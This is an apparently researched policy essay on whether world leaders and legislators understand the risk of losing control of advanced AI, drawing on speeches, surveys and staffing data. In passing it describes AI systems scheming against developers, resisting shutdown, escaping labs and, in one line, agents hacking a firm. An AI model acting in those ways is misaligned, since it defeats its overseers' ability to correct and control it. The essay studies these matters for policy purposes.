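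### Xi Jinping and the dialogue with Washington

Xi has spoken of human control of AI for longer than Trump has. In October 2023 he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that AI should always remain under human control. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. In July 2026 he announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026) presents as a public good for improving global governance.

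Xi's emphasis depends on his audience. At the White House on 24 September, he urged that AI remain "under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). *Trump hails 'great friendship' as Xi ugres US, China to keep AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he also spoke of the two countries' shared responsibility for human development. He repeated the point about control to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official text of his speech to the other APEC leaders that day, the passage on innovation calls AI an engine of growth, recommends its "broad application" and mentions no danger (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). He may believe both that AI needs control and that it should be widely used. But he repeats the stock phrase "under human control" without saying how control might be lost, and it could also mean something closer to control by the state.

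The AI dialogue between China and the United States grew out of trade talks. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during economic consultations a few days before the September summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On the morning of the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Xi asked for safeguards the same day. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House soon afterwards announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

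On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said that the talks should prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). An alert channel would help if an AI system attacked computers in one country and the victims suspected the other government, but it would do little to stop anyone from building such a system.

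After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes further than November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it covers only military use of AI, not an AI system that escapes from a company's laboratory. KJZZ found no details of what the joint guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

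Bessent did not want any of this to slow American companies. In the interview where he described the military agreement, he said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep working at the frontier. The two governments have not agreed to anything that an inspector could verify, so the dialogue does not yet show whether a verifiable agreement would soften American opposition to regulation.

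### Three British prime ministers

Rishi Sunak heard the warning from the companies in May 2023, when he met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The joint statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. In a speech that October he quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction, and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity "could lose control of AI completely". He added that people needn't lose sleep over it yet. He made the subject a priority, hosting the Bletchley Park summit a week later and setting up the institute that now tests frontier models. But he declined to rush into regulation, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

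Sunak's position was coherent, because a government can reasonably begin by funding research into a risk that looks real, improbable and badly understood. Labour's ministers then used stronger language and took longer to explain why no law followed. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez quotes a speech that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave to the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Kyle cited a warning in an international scientific report that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

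Kyle had clearly passed the first three steps, at least in public, since he knew of the risk, could say where it came from and called it real. He also ran the department responsible for the promised AI bill, which was delayed that same month. The government's policy therefore fell short of "at all costs", and ignorance on Kyle's part can't explain why. Keir Starmer, his prime minister, emphasised the benefits. In June 2026 Starmer told London Tech Week that Britain was "on the precipice of something truly extraordinary", although he also asked technology companies to do more to keep people safe (Moore, 2026).

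Andy Burnham, who succeeded him in July, began cautiously. In Parliament on 9 September, the day Hubinger backed Coxon's warning, Burnham said AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that he had given Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table. Darren Jones, a former minister, was already calling for an international treaty on superintelligence.

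On 30 November Burnham went much further, telling a committee of senior MPs that AI capable of building better AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and that the world was at a "tipping point" beyond which the technology could do significant harm. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) also reports that he cited the AI Security Institute's view that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though he made clear that the institute was not certain. 10 Downing Street's account of his evidence explains that an AI that improves itself without human direction may change in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling.

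Burnham has given one of the fullest accounts of the risk by any head of government. He explained how control could be lost, admitted the uncertainty, and created a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair himself. The Budget had also put another £500 million towards testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services. But his main remedy is a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will agree at a summit in November 2027. If the world really is at a tipping point, a year is a long time to wait. Other countries can also delay or weaken the agreement. He did not say why Britain could not legislate in the meantime for companies that operate there.

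Burnham may have used stronger language because a cyberattack had just taken some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline. He said that AI tools had enabled the attack. A prime minister would have to say something about AI after that, but he wouldn't have to bring up self-improving systems, and the attack is not evidence that they are near.

### Europe, India and Israel

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen read the one-sentence statement on extinction aloud to the European Parliament in September 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation. Three months later, French President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented or produced. His government was resisting binding duties for general-purpose models at the time.

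Macron hosted the Paris summit in February 2025 and used it to promote €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. He said that rules were necessary for people to trust the technology, but that Europe had to simplify its own. He must have known the case for worry, because the scientific report that Kyle cited in Munich was prepared for his summit. Within one week, he and Kyle, a British minister, drew on the same evidence but emphasised nearly opposite things. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, partly because the text contained too little about national security.

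Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, co-chaired the Paris summit. He acknowledged there that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, and answered that only humans hold the key to their common future. This is weak reassurance, because the worry is that humans might lose control of that future. But it shows that he had heard the argument and thought it worth answering in front of other leaders.

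Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, was more direct at the United Nations in September 2023. After listing crime, unemployment and AI-driven wars, he warned of a greater threat, that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". A few days earlier he had discussed AI in California with Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the risk. His speech suggests that a leader can learn the idea quickly from people he is willing to listen to. Israel did not subsequently pass a frontier AI law, and within weeks of the speech his government was at war.

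### Why a speech is poor evidence of belief

Leaders choose their words for an audience. Starmer was speaking to investors and founders at London Tech Week, and Kyle to defence officials in Munich, so each had a reason to stress what he did. The difference between their statements may reflect their audiences as much as their own views. Unscripted answers are somewhat better evidence of what a leader thinks. Trump was answering reporters as he left Dallas when he spoke about extinction, so his reply is probably better evidence of his own view than the careful sentence about "bad elements" in a summit speech.

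Some statements are also moves in a negotiation. If Trump had said in September that he feared extinction, he would have signalled to Xi that America might make concessions in exchange for a slowdown. Xi had something to gain from calling for openness. AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reports that he appealed for cooperation on AI the same week Washington tightened controls on exporting advanced chips to China. Both men may have meant what they said, but each would have had reason to say it whatever he believed.

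Leaders are especially unreliable when they describe each other's views. On 24 September, Trump said that China, like him, wanted no change, the same day Xi was asking for safeguards. The White House then announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The official English text of Xi's APEC speech two months later still uses "artificial intelligence".

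A speech may also reflect its drafters' views more than the speaker's. In May 2025 von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that AI had once been expected to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that the Commission now expected this "next year". When researchers asked for the evidence, the Commission released documents that cited public statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. That November a group of scientists asked her to withdraw the claim, objecting that she had repeated the marketing of companies that sell AI.

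The forecast might still be good, since the heads of AI companies see systems before anyone else. But von der Leyen used it to argue for a more flexible budget and gave no sign of having weighed it. That sentence therefore doesn't show whether she understands the risk. A busy politician can repeat a badly sourced line even about something she knows well.

### Who briefs leaders, and what they hear in private

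Private advice to a leader would be better evidence, and Burnham made some of it public. The day before he spoke to MPs, the directors of the AI Security Institute sent him a letter about the growing risks, and he asked for it to be published. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) says that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham's public warning therefore closely followed his official advice. Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors, had advised Sunak on AI in 2023, so at least some expertise remained after two changes of prime minister.

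Burnham also spoke to Amodei and Hassabis that weekend, and planned to call Altman. He asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were and what governments should do. These executives know things that no official knows, but they also have a large stake in what governments do, so a government has good reason to pay for its own technical institute. Trump has less of this kind of help. The Associated Press puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent. Huang, whose company sold the chips that much of AI runs on, was at the Trump–Xi summits in May and September.

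Chinese leaders get scientific advice too. At the Politburo's study session in April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor of AI, lectured the members before Xi spoke. The official report summarises Xi's remarks but not the lecture.

Advisers' accounts of the leaders they served are revealing but rarely neutral. In 2023 Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told a reporter that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by AI. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how a few seconds of speech could be used to clone a voice. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, which Reed said gave him more to worry about. Within months, Biden signed the order that made developers report their safety tests. This is roughly what the ignorance explanation predicts, although Biden was alarmed mostly by AI's use for deception and by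 a fictional film. Reed told the story when the White House was presenting the order, and he had reason to portray Biden as engaged.

A leader can have an adviser who understands the dangers of AI well and still hear mostly about growth. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, advised two British prime ministers with different priorities. He helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, and said publicly in June 2023 that within about two years AI could enable attacks that kill many people. Starmer's government asked him about opportunities, and he wrote a plan to expand the use of AI across the economy, which Starmer adopted in January 2025. The plan also recommended continued support for the AI Security Institute.

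If leaders privately fear AI more than they can admit, as the constraint explanation suggests, they will probably say so after leaving office. Sunak described loss of control in 2023 and no longer leads a government or a party. But what he says now about the danger or regulation is an imperfect test of this prediction, because he became a paid adviser to two of the companies concerned, Anthropic and Microsoft, in October 2025.

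## What do legislators know and believe?

Most of the evidence about legislators concerns how familiar they feel with AI, or which level of government they want to regulate it. Hardly anyone has tested whether they know the argument that people could lose control of AI. One search of public statements found that about 20 of the 535 members of the US Congress had taken human-level AI seriously by around the end of 2025, and only about half of those were clearly worried about its safety. American national security officials who work on AI seem far more concerned, although members of Congress haven't been asked the same question. In a 2026 survey, the officials' median estimate was a one-in-three chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years.

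Being familiar with AI products, knowing the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, and believing that argument are three different things. An aide may draft speeches with a chatbot every day without ever having wondered whether an AI system might resist being switched off. A member of the House of Lords may have followed the argument in a newspaper and think it false, despite never having used a chatbot. People who complain that politicians don't understand AI often cite evidence about their familiarity with products, which has little bearing on whether they understand the danger.

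Policymakers in Washington are quickly increasing their use of AI products. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% of whom said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. AI is now about as common a source for them as experts or web searches, but the survey doesn't show whether any of them have asked it about loss of control.

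### British parliamentarians

Between 3 and 31 May 2023, YouGov surveyed 108 MPs for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. Carter adds in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* that 44% were more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, 27% were more pessimistic, and 29% were unsure. Of the MPs surveyed, 63% expected AI's impact to be distributed unfairly across society, while 9% expected it to be distributed fairly.

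YouGov matched the sample to the make-up of the House of Commons, but it included only 108 of 650 members, so the 23% could easily be off by seven points in either direction. A bigger weakness is that the MPs rated themselves. Someone who has read a lot about AI may feel less sure of its implications than someone who has read a single optimistic article, so the 23% aren't necessarily the best informed. The uses of AI that YouGov asked about were also ordinary ones, such as spam filters, credit scores and content moderation.

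The 23% figure is also too old to show much about Parliament now. Most of the MPs probably answered before the one-sentence statement on extinction came out on 30 May, a day before the survey closed. About half the members elected in July 2024 were new to the Commons.

Only 6% of MPs in the 2023 survey thought that existing regulators had the skills and expertise to regulate AI. Three years later, Baroness Lloyd defended the absence of an AI bill on the ground that each sector's regulators understand its risks best. That argument would have reassured very few MPs in 2023, though the regulators may have improved since then.

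The other British estimate comes from ControlAI, whose adviser García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. By this estimate, 80–85% of them were "only somewhat familiar with AI", and their experience rarely went beyond occasionally using a chatbot for a task such as writing a speech. Just over a third of those briefed, about 25 people, were MPs. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

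The estimate is an impression from conversations, without a questionnaire or a definition of "somewhat familiar". ControlAI exists to inform politicians, so it has an interest in finding them uninformed. But people who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI risk are probably more curious about it than their colleagues, and García Martínez at first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, so familiarity among all parliamentarians could be even lower. The estimate is mainly about familiarity with AI products. It doesn't show that four-fifths of British parliamentarians had never heard of the risk of catastrophe, or that they wouldn't follow the argument if somebody explained it.

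### What parliamentarians get wrong

The briefings are more useful as a record of particular mistakes and objections. Some people García Martínez met wrongly assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. It would only have to work out, correctly, that the approach its developers intended is not the best way to reach its goal. Others judged the technology by the products they had tried, like the staffer who said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes" and not even very good ones. We would expect both mistakes if ignorance explained slow regulation, and an hour of explanation could correct them.

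Another parliamentarian, told about the risks, replied that if a company's AI were unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. The parliamentarian was mistaken about companies more than about AI. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but within five days he was reinstated and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had complained about his lack of candour, not about a dangerous model, but the episode suggests that directors can struggle to overrule a chief executive whom staff and investors want to keep.

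Two other reactions don't come from ignorance. Some parliamentarians suspected that chief executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment, which García Martínez calls a fair concern. Others were defeatist, asking how governments that can't even get videos of suicides off the internet could manage something this powerful. These parliamentarians may already accept the risk but doubt that a law would work.

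Ignorance, disagreement and a sense of powerlessness all came up in the same series of meetings, among people ControlAI groups together as unfamiliar with AI. García Martínez doesn't report how many people each applied to, so we can't tell from the briefings which is most common.

### Congress on the record

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post from around the end of 2025, describes an attempt to use AI models to review what every member of Congress has said about AI, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements about AI. GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how concerned they were about a risk to humanity, and how preoccupied they were with China.

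The search found no substantial quotations for 151 of the members. The author judged that "roughly 20" of the others took AGI seriously, and listed 21 names with a short description of each. Sorting those descriptions by party is more informative than the total.

| | Concerned about safety | Partly or possibly concerned | Mainly concerned with China or the AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, and Bernie Sanders (independent) | 9 | 1 | 1 |
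| Republicans | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Members who expect very capable AI are split almost evenly between the parties, but they disagree about what to fear. Eleven of them, about 2% of Congress, had publicly shown clear concern about safety. Seven take AGI just as seriously but worry mainly about losing a race to China. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has said that if America falls behind China in AI, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". She evidently knows that people talk about other risks but ranks them lower. For these seven, disagreement is a better explanation than ignorance.

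The method is crude. The author spot-checked the scores and found them reasonable but noisy. Lists like this also go out of date quickly. Senator Elissa Slotkin is listed as concerned mostly about China, but in March 2026 she introduced a bill to restrict the military's use of AI in lethal force, domestic surveillance and nuclear weapons. One reader, who had recently started working in politics, warned in the comments that a member can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. It is just as possible that some of the 151 silent members are worried but see nothing to gain from mentioning it.

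The post also claims that those who know the technology fear it, citing the technical training of three of the members most concerned about safety. Bill Foster is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Three people are too few to support the claim, and Beyer may have gone back to university because AI already worried him. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the House's main draft bill on AI, is a counterexample, since he has a master's degree in artificial intelligence but isn't on the list.

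A hearing can reveal a little more than a search for quotations, because members have to engage with witnesses who know the subject. In June 2025 the House select committee on China held a hearing on keeping America's lead in AI. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked the witnesses whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values.

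Tokuda's question contains the core of the loss-of-control argument, including the point that it doesn't matter much whose system it is. But staff often write members' questions, so it may reflect her office's understanding more than her own. The blog post lists her among the members concerned about safety, while noting that it relies on very few statements. One good question at a hearing may determine whether some members appear on the list.

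### What congressional aides report

Congressional aides can describe what their members think without naming them, so they might reveal concerns that the members don't voice in public. *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, a Punchbowl News survey of senior aides, appears to date from early 2024. In it, 63% said it was important to their member that Congress prioritise legislation to reduce the potential risks of AI (71% in Democratic offices and 55% in Republican ones). Only 14% said it was unimportant. But when asked what Congress was likely to pass that year, just 13% named AI regulation.

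The fifty-point gap between wanting a law and expecting one fits the constraint explanation, but it is fairly weak evidence. An aide loses nothing by calling a law important, and "potential risks" could mean deepfakes or lost jobs rather than catastrophe. Aides did expect some bills to pass. 82% thought Congress would renew the law governing the aviation regulator, and 61% expected a farm bill. But all the bills that a majority expected to pass would renew or fund something that already existed. Aides thought new rules on other subjects were about as unlikely as an AI law, with 20% expecting them for rail safety, 13% for banking for the marijuana industry and 10% for prescription drug prices. The obstacles to an AI law may therefore have little to do with AI.

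Two years of rapid progress in AI did not make aides more optimistic that Congress would pass AI legislation. In April 2026, Punchbowl News found that 11% of aides (18% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats) thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025) had found somewhat higher expectations for a narrower measure, with 25% expecting Congress to override state AI rules in 2026. Neither survey question measured whether aides wanted these laws.

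Another series of polls, Capitol Pulse, asks aides who should regulate AI. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% wanted a combination of federal and state rules and 37% wanted federal rules only. State rules alone and presidential orders got 3% each. These answers add up to 100%, so the poll apparently had no option for aides who wanted no regulation. Such aides exist, since 23% of Republican aides in a separate Capitol Pulse poll that HillFaith describes said that private industry, not government, should come first in regulating AI.

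Across both parties, 86% of aides in that second poll chose government. The published breakdown gives 88% for aides over 30 and 94% for younger ones, and the total shouldn't be lower than both. HillFaith says the 86% is an average of the two parties' figures, which may explain the mismatch. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) puts the total number of aides at about 12,000, but HillFaith doesn't say how many answered either poll, so the share who responded is unknown.

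Even a perfect poll of legislators on overriding state AI laws would reveal little about their views on AI catastrophe. In November 2025 the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) surveyed its members, and a supermajority opposed attaching such an override to the annual defence bill. In its statement, the caucus cited inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes, and chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Members can feel strongly about AI law for reasons like these without having any view on whether people might lose control of advanced AI.

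### State and local officials

State legislators have done more than Congress to regulate frontier AI, but the best survey of their views predates ChatGPT. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports on a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Answers came from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans were slightly overrepresented, but the respondents otherwise looked fairly typical of state legislators. With so few responding, though, those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

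The questions covered what legislators already knew about AI, whether they thought its benefits outweighed its risks, and how they would trade off ethics and human rights against innovation. The answers and four case studies of state legislation showed broad bipartisan support for AI policy, even for kinds of regulation that might have divided the parties. Jacobson and colleagues think AI was still too new for either party to have a settled position on it. They see signs that agreement has since weakened, as lobbying became better coordinated and AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties.

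If so, legislators in the two parties may have grown further apart as they learned more about AI. A campaign to inform them could then increase their disagreement as well as their knowledge, particularly if each party learns from its own allies.

Researchers also surveyed local elected officials in American counties, cities and townships before and after ChatGPT's release, with 524 respondents in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Most expected AI to create significant risks for society over the following decades, with surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation among their concerns. Many also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. These samples are much larger than those in the surveys of national legislators, but local officials have no power over frontier AI companies. Their answers show that a politician can expect serious harm from AI without thinking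 of mass death or loss of control.

### National security officials

The survey with the most direct questions about catastrophe mostly sampled people who aren't legislators. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey, which the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Of 350 people invited through professional networks, 111 completed it. About 87% had served in the US government, with a median of ten years. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive as saying that the group included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council.

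About 17% of those with government experience, roughly 16 people, had worked in Congress as members, as staff, or in one of its support agencies. That is too few to draw conclusions about Congress in particular.

| Event | Respondents' estimates |
|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half ranged from 15% to 75% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more |
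| AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most put the chance below 1% |

These answers seem inconsistent, because a chance of extinction below 1% would be remarkably optimistic if people lost control of advanced AI for good. The most likely explanation is that many respondents understood "outside human control" as something milder. The phrase could describe a single program that escapes its operators for an afternoon. Several respondents worried about a gradual erosion of oversight, in which people no longer know what they have handed over to AI and lose the skills to take it back. Some may also think that AI could escape human control without killing anyone. So the 33% isn't an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and it may not even be an estimate of permanent loss of control.

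The survey's organisers have sometimes overstated its results. According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but their median estimate of the chance was only one in three. In the report's foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired general write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 people, who make up 31% of the whole sample. Nine of the 34 put the risk in the same range as their limit, so only about 25 clearly thought the danger exceeded what society should accept.

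The respondents were also far from typical officials. More than 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who think AI is important. However, all the answers came in before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked another firm, and the same people might give higher estimates now.

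Even this group ranked misuse of AI above loss of control. When asked to rank the top threats that AI poses to US national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, and 51% included automated disinformation. Only 39% chose the gradual transfer of human agency to AI systems, the same share that chose weaknesses in the security of AI systems. A well-informed official can think loss of control is quite likely and still spend more time on Chinese or Russian hackers. More briefings on how AI works are unlikely to change those priorities.

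In open comments, respondents widely agreed that their colleagues in the national security community underestimate the pace of AI and adapt slowly. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise. These insiders' comments support the ignorance explanation, though experts in any field tend to think the people around them don't take their subject seriously enough.

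The same respondents also described constraints. When they chose the most significant gaps in America's defences against AI threats, 59% picked the speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and companies. Several said that no process exists for turning a warning sign of losing control into a decision. An official who fully understood the risk would still face that problem.

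### The missing questions

Each study captures something different, and the middle column below is the emptiest.

| Source | Familiarity with AI | Knowledge of the catastrophe argument | Belief in the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraise | Self-rated | Not measured | General optimism or pessimism |
| García Martínez | Briefer's impression | Examples of mistakes | Objections, without numbers |
| *What Washington Says About AGI* | Not measured | Inferred from public statements | Inferred from public statements |
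| Hawkins | Use of AI as a source | Not measured | Not measured |
| Punchbowl News | Not measured | Not measured | Priority for unspecified AI risks |
| Jacobson and colleagues | Self-rated | Not measured | Benefits against risks in general |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Self-reported use and concepts | Not tested | Probabilities |

None of these studies reports how many sitting national legislators can explain why people might lose control of an AI system. Researchers could easily ask MPs or members of Congress whether they know what instrumental convergence means, as Field did with AI experts. Most of the experts didn't know, so the comparison would be fair to the politicians. A legislator may understand the idea without knowing the term, so a good survey would also ask for an explanation in plain words.

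Legislators' private concern is just as poorly measured. Punchbowl could ask the congressional aides it surveys to say anonymously whether their member worries more about AI catastrophe than he or she admits in public. It would also be useful to ask legislators who accept that the risk is serious what has kept them from acting: party leaders, a lack of votes, fear of helping China, more urgent business, or doubt that any law would work.

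## Where do legislators get their knowledge of AI?

Most legislators rely on other people to explain AI to them. Much of this explaining comes from outsiders because legislators' own offices are small and busy, and many of those outsiders want something from a future law. A shortage of experts is only part of the problem. In 2023 the US Senate heard from more than 150 experts and concluded that committees should study the gravest risks further. Many members also have little reason to learn about AI, because one member's knowledge rarely changes a law.

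### Small offices with other work to do

Members of the US House employed an average of about 15 people each in 2023, nearly seven of them in the member's district, according to Petersen (2023) in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*. The law caps an office at 18 permanent staff and four others, such as part-timers. British MPs have fewer staff; their staffing budget assumes a "notional" office of five full-time employees, although many MPs hire more, according to Nichols (2026) in *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*.

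Only some of these people work on policy. Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* puts legislative staff at about 21% of the House workforce. IPSA's *A brief history of taking the constituent seriously* gives a figure of 34% for research and policy in MPs' offices.

| | US House of Representatives | UK House of Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Staff per member | About 15 | Budget for 5 |
| Share working on policy | About 21% | 34% |
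| Policy staff in a typical office | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Staff closest to constituents | Nearly 7 work in the district | 39% do casework |

A legislator's few staff have to cover every subject that comes to a vote, so hardly any office can spare someone to work only on AI. García Martínez, who briefed British parliamentarians for ControlAI, calls capacity "the main limiting factor". Most of the aides she met wanted to learn more about AI but said they lacked the time. Some members of the House of Lords had no staff of their own.

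More money might not solve this in Britain. Outside London, an MP's staffing budget rose 77% before adjusting for inflation, from £155,930 in 2019–20 to £276,540 in 2026–27, according to IPSA's *Consultation on the framework for setting MPs' budgets*. Nichols says most MPs underspend their budgets. But constituents' demand for help with housing, benefits and visas has grown too. In *Casework Crisis*, Lilly reports MPs posting figures that imply tens of thousands of cases a year, and argues that casework is keeping MPs from their other roles.

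Staff who learn about AI often leave. LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff, publishes a turnover index on which 0.5 means that half of an office's staff, weighted by salary, left within a year. LegiStorm (2026) reports averages of 0.72 for the House and 0.29 for the Senate in 2025. That year was unusual because many Republican aides moved to the new administration. Also in 2025, 755 former congressional employees registered as lobbyists, over 45% more than in 2024, so private clients now benefit from some of what these employees learned at public expense.

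The members also change. By April 2026, 56 members of Congress had decided to step down, the most in over three decades according to Brookings (2026). Britain elected 335 new MPs in 2024, the largest intake since 1945 (Thomas, *Understanding Members of Parliament*). Half the Commons was new, so anyone who had briefed the previous members on AI had to start again with their replacements.

### The office Congress closed

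Congress once employed its own experts to study new technology. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and put a board of six senators and six representatives in charge, with equal numbers from each party. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Its staff consulted outside specialists, set out what was known, and described the policy choices without recommending one. A 1985 report on research in information technology included a case study of AI.

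Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they began with Congress. In 1995 they stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Critics said that other bodies could do its work and that its reports often arrived too late to affect a vote. Some conservatives also thought it was biased, partly because it had doubted that Ronald Reagan's space-based missile defence would work. House committee staff fell by about a third in the same year, from 1,947 to 1,258 in Petersen's count, and had fallen to 1,170 by 2023.

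For some years nothing replaced the OTA. The Congressional Research Service continued to answer members' questions, and the National Academies wrote reports when Congress or an agency commissioned them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, began trial technology assessments in 2002. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has since assessed generative AI.

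Senior congressional aides have reported a shortage of nonpartisan expertise. In a 2016 survey used in the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress*, 81% called access to good nonpartisan expertise within Congress very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with it. Access may have improved since then. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports that the share who were very satisfied rose by 20 points between 2022 and 2023. However, only 138 aides answered the later survey, a 5% response rate, and most felt overwhelmed by their jobs.

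Britain kept its equivalent of the OTA, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). It began in 1989 with charitable money, and Parliament took over its funding in the 1990s. POST is much smaller than the OTA was and is best known for briefings of about four pages, which outside experts review before publication. Doctoral students on placements, often funded by research councils or learned societies, write many of them. POST published a briefing on the policy implications of AI in January 2024.

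Britain has the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology and still lacks a law on frontier AI, so the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) may not explain why the United States has no federal AI law. OTA reports often took more than a year, by which time the AI models they described would have been out of date. The office could still have offered staff whom both parties trusted and who were independent of AI companies and campaigns. A senator who heard opposite predictions from two experts could have asked those staff which assumptions explained the disagreement.

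### Who does the explaining

Harvard's Belfer Center lists other sources of scientific and technical information for Congress, including executive agencies, think tanks, universities, charities, lobbyists and industry associations. Congressional offices also bring in experts temporarily, as fellows or on loan from agencies.

AI companies have an advantage over legislators' other sources because only they know what their unreleased models can do. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* describes two classified briefings in 2026, in which the companies told aides to the House Homeland Security Committee about new models that could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with congressional committees that week. But companies that brief legislators also choose what to emphasise. Several British MPs and their aides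 told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that hearing about the risks was a refreshing change.

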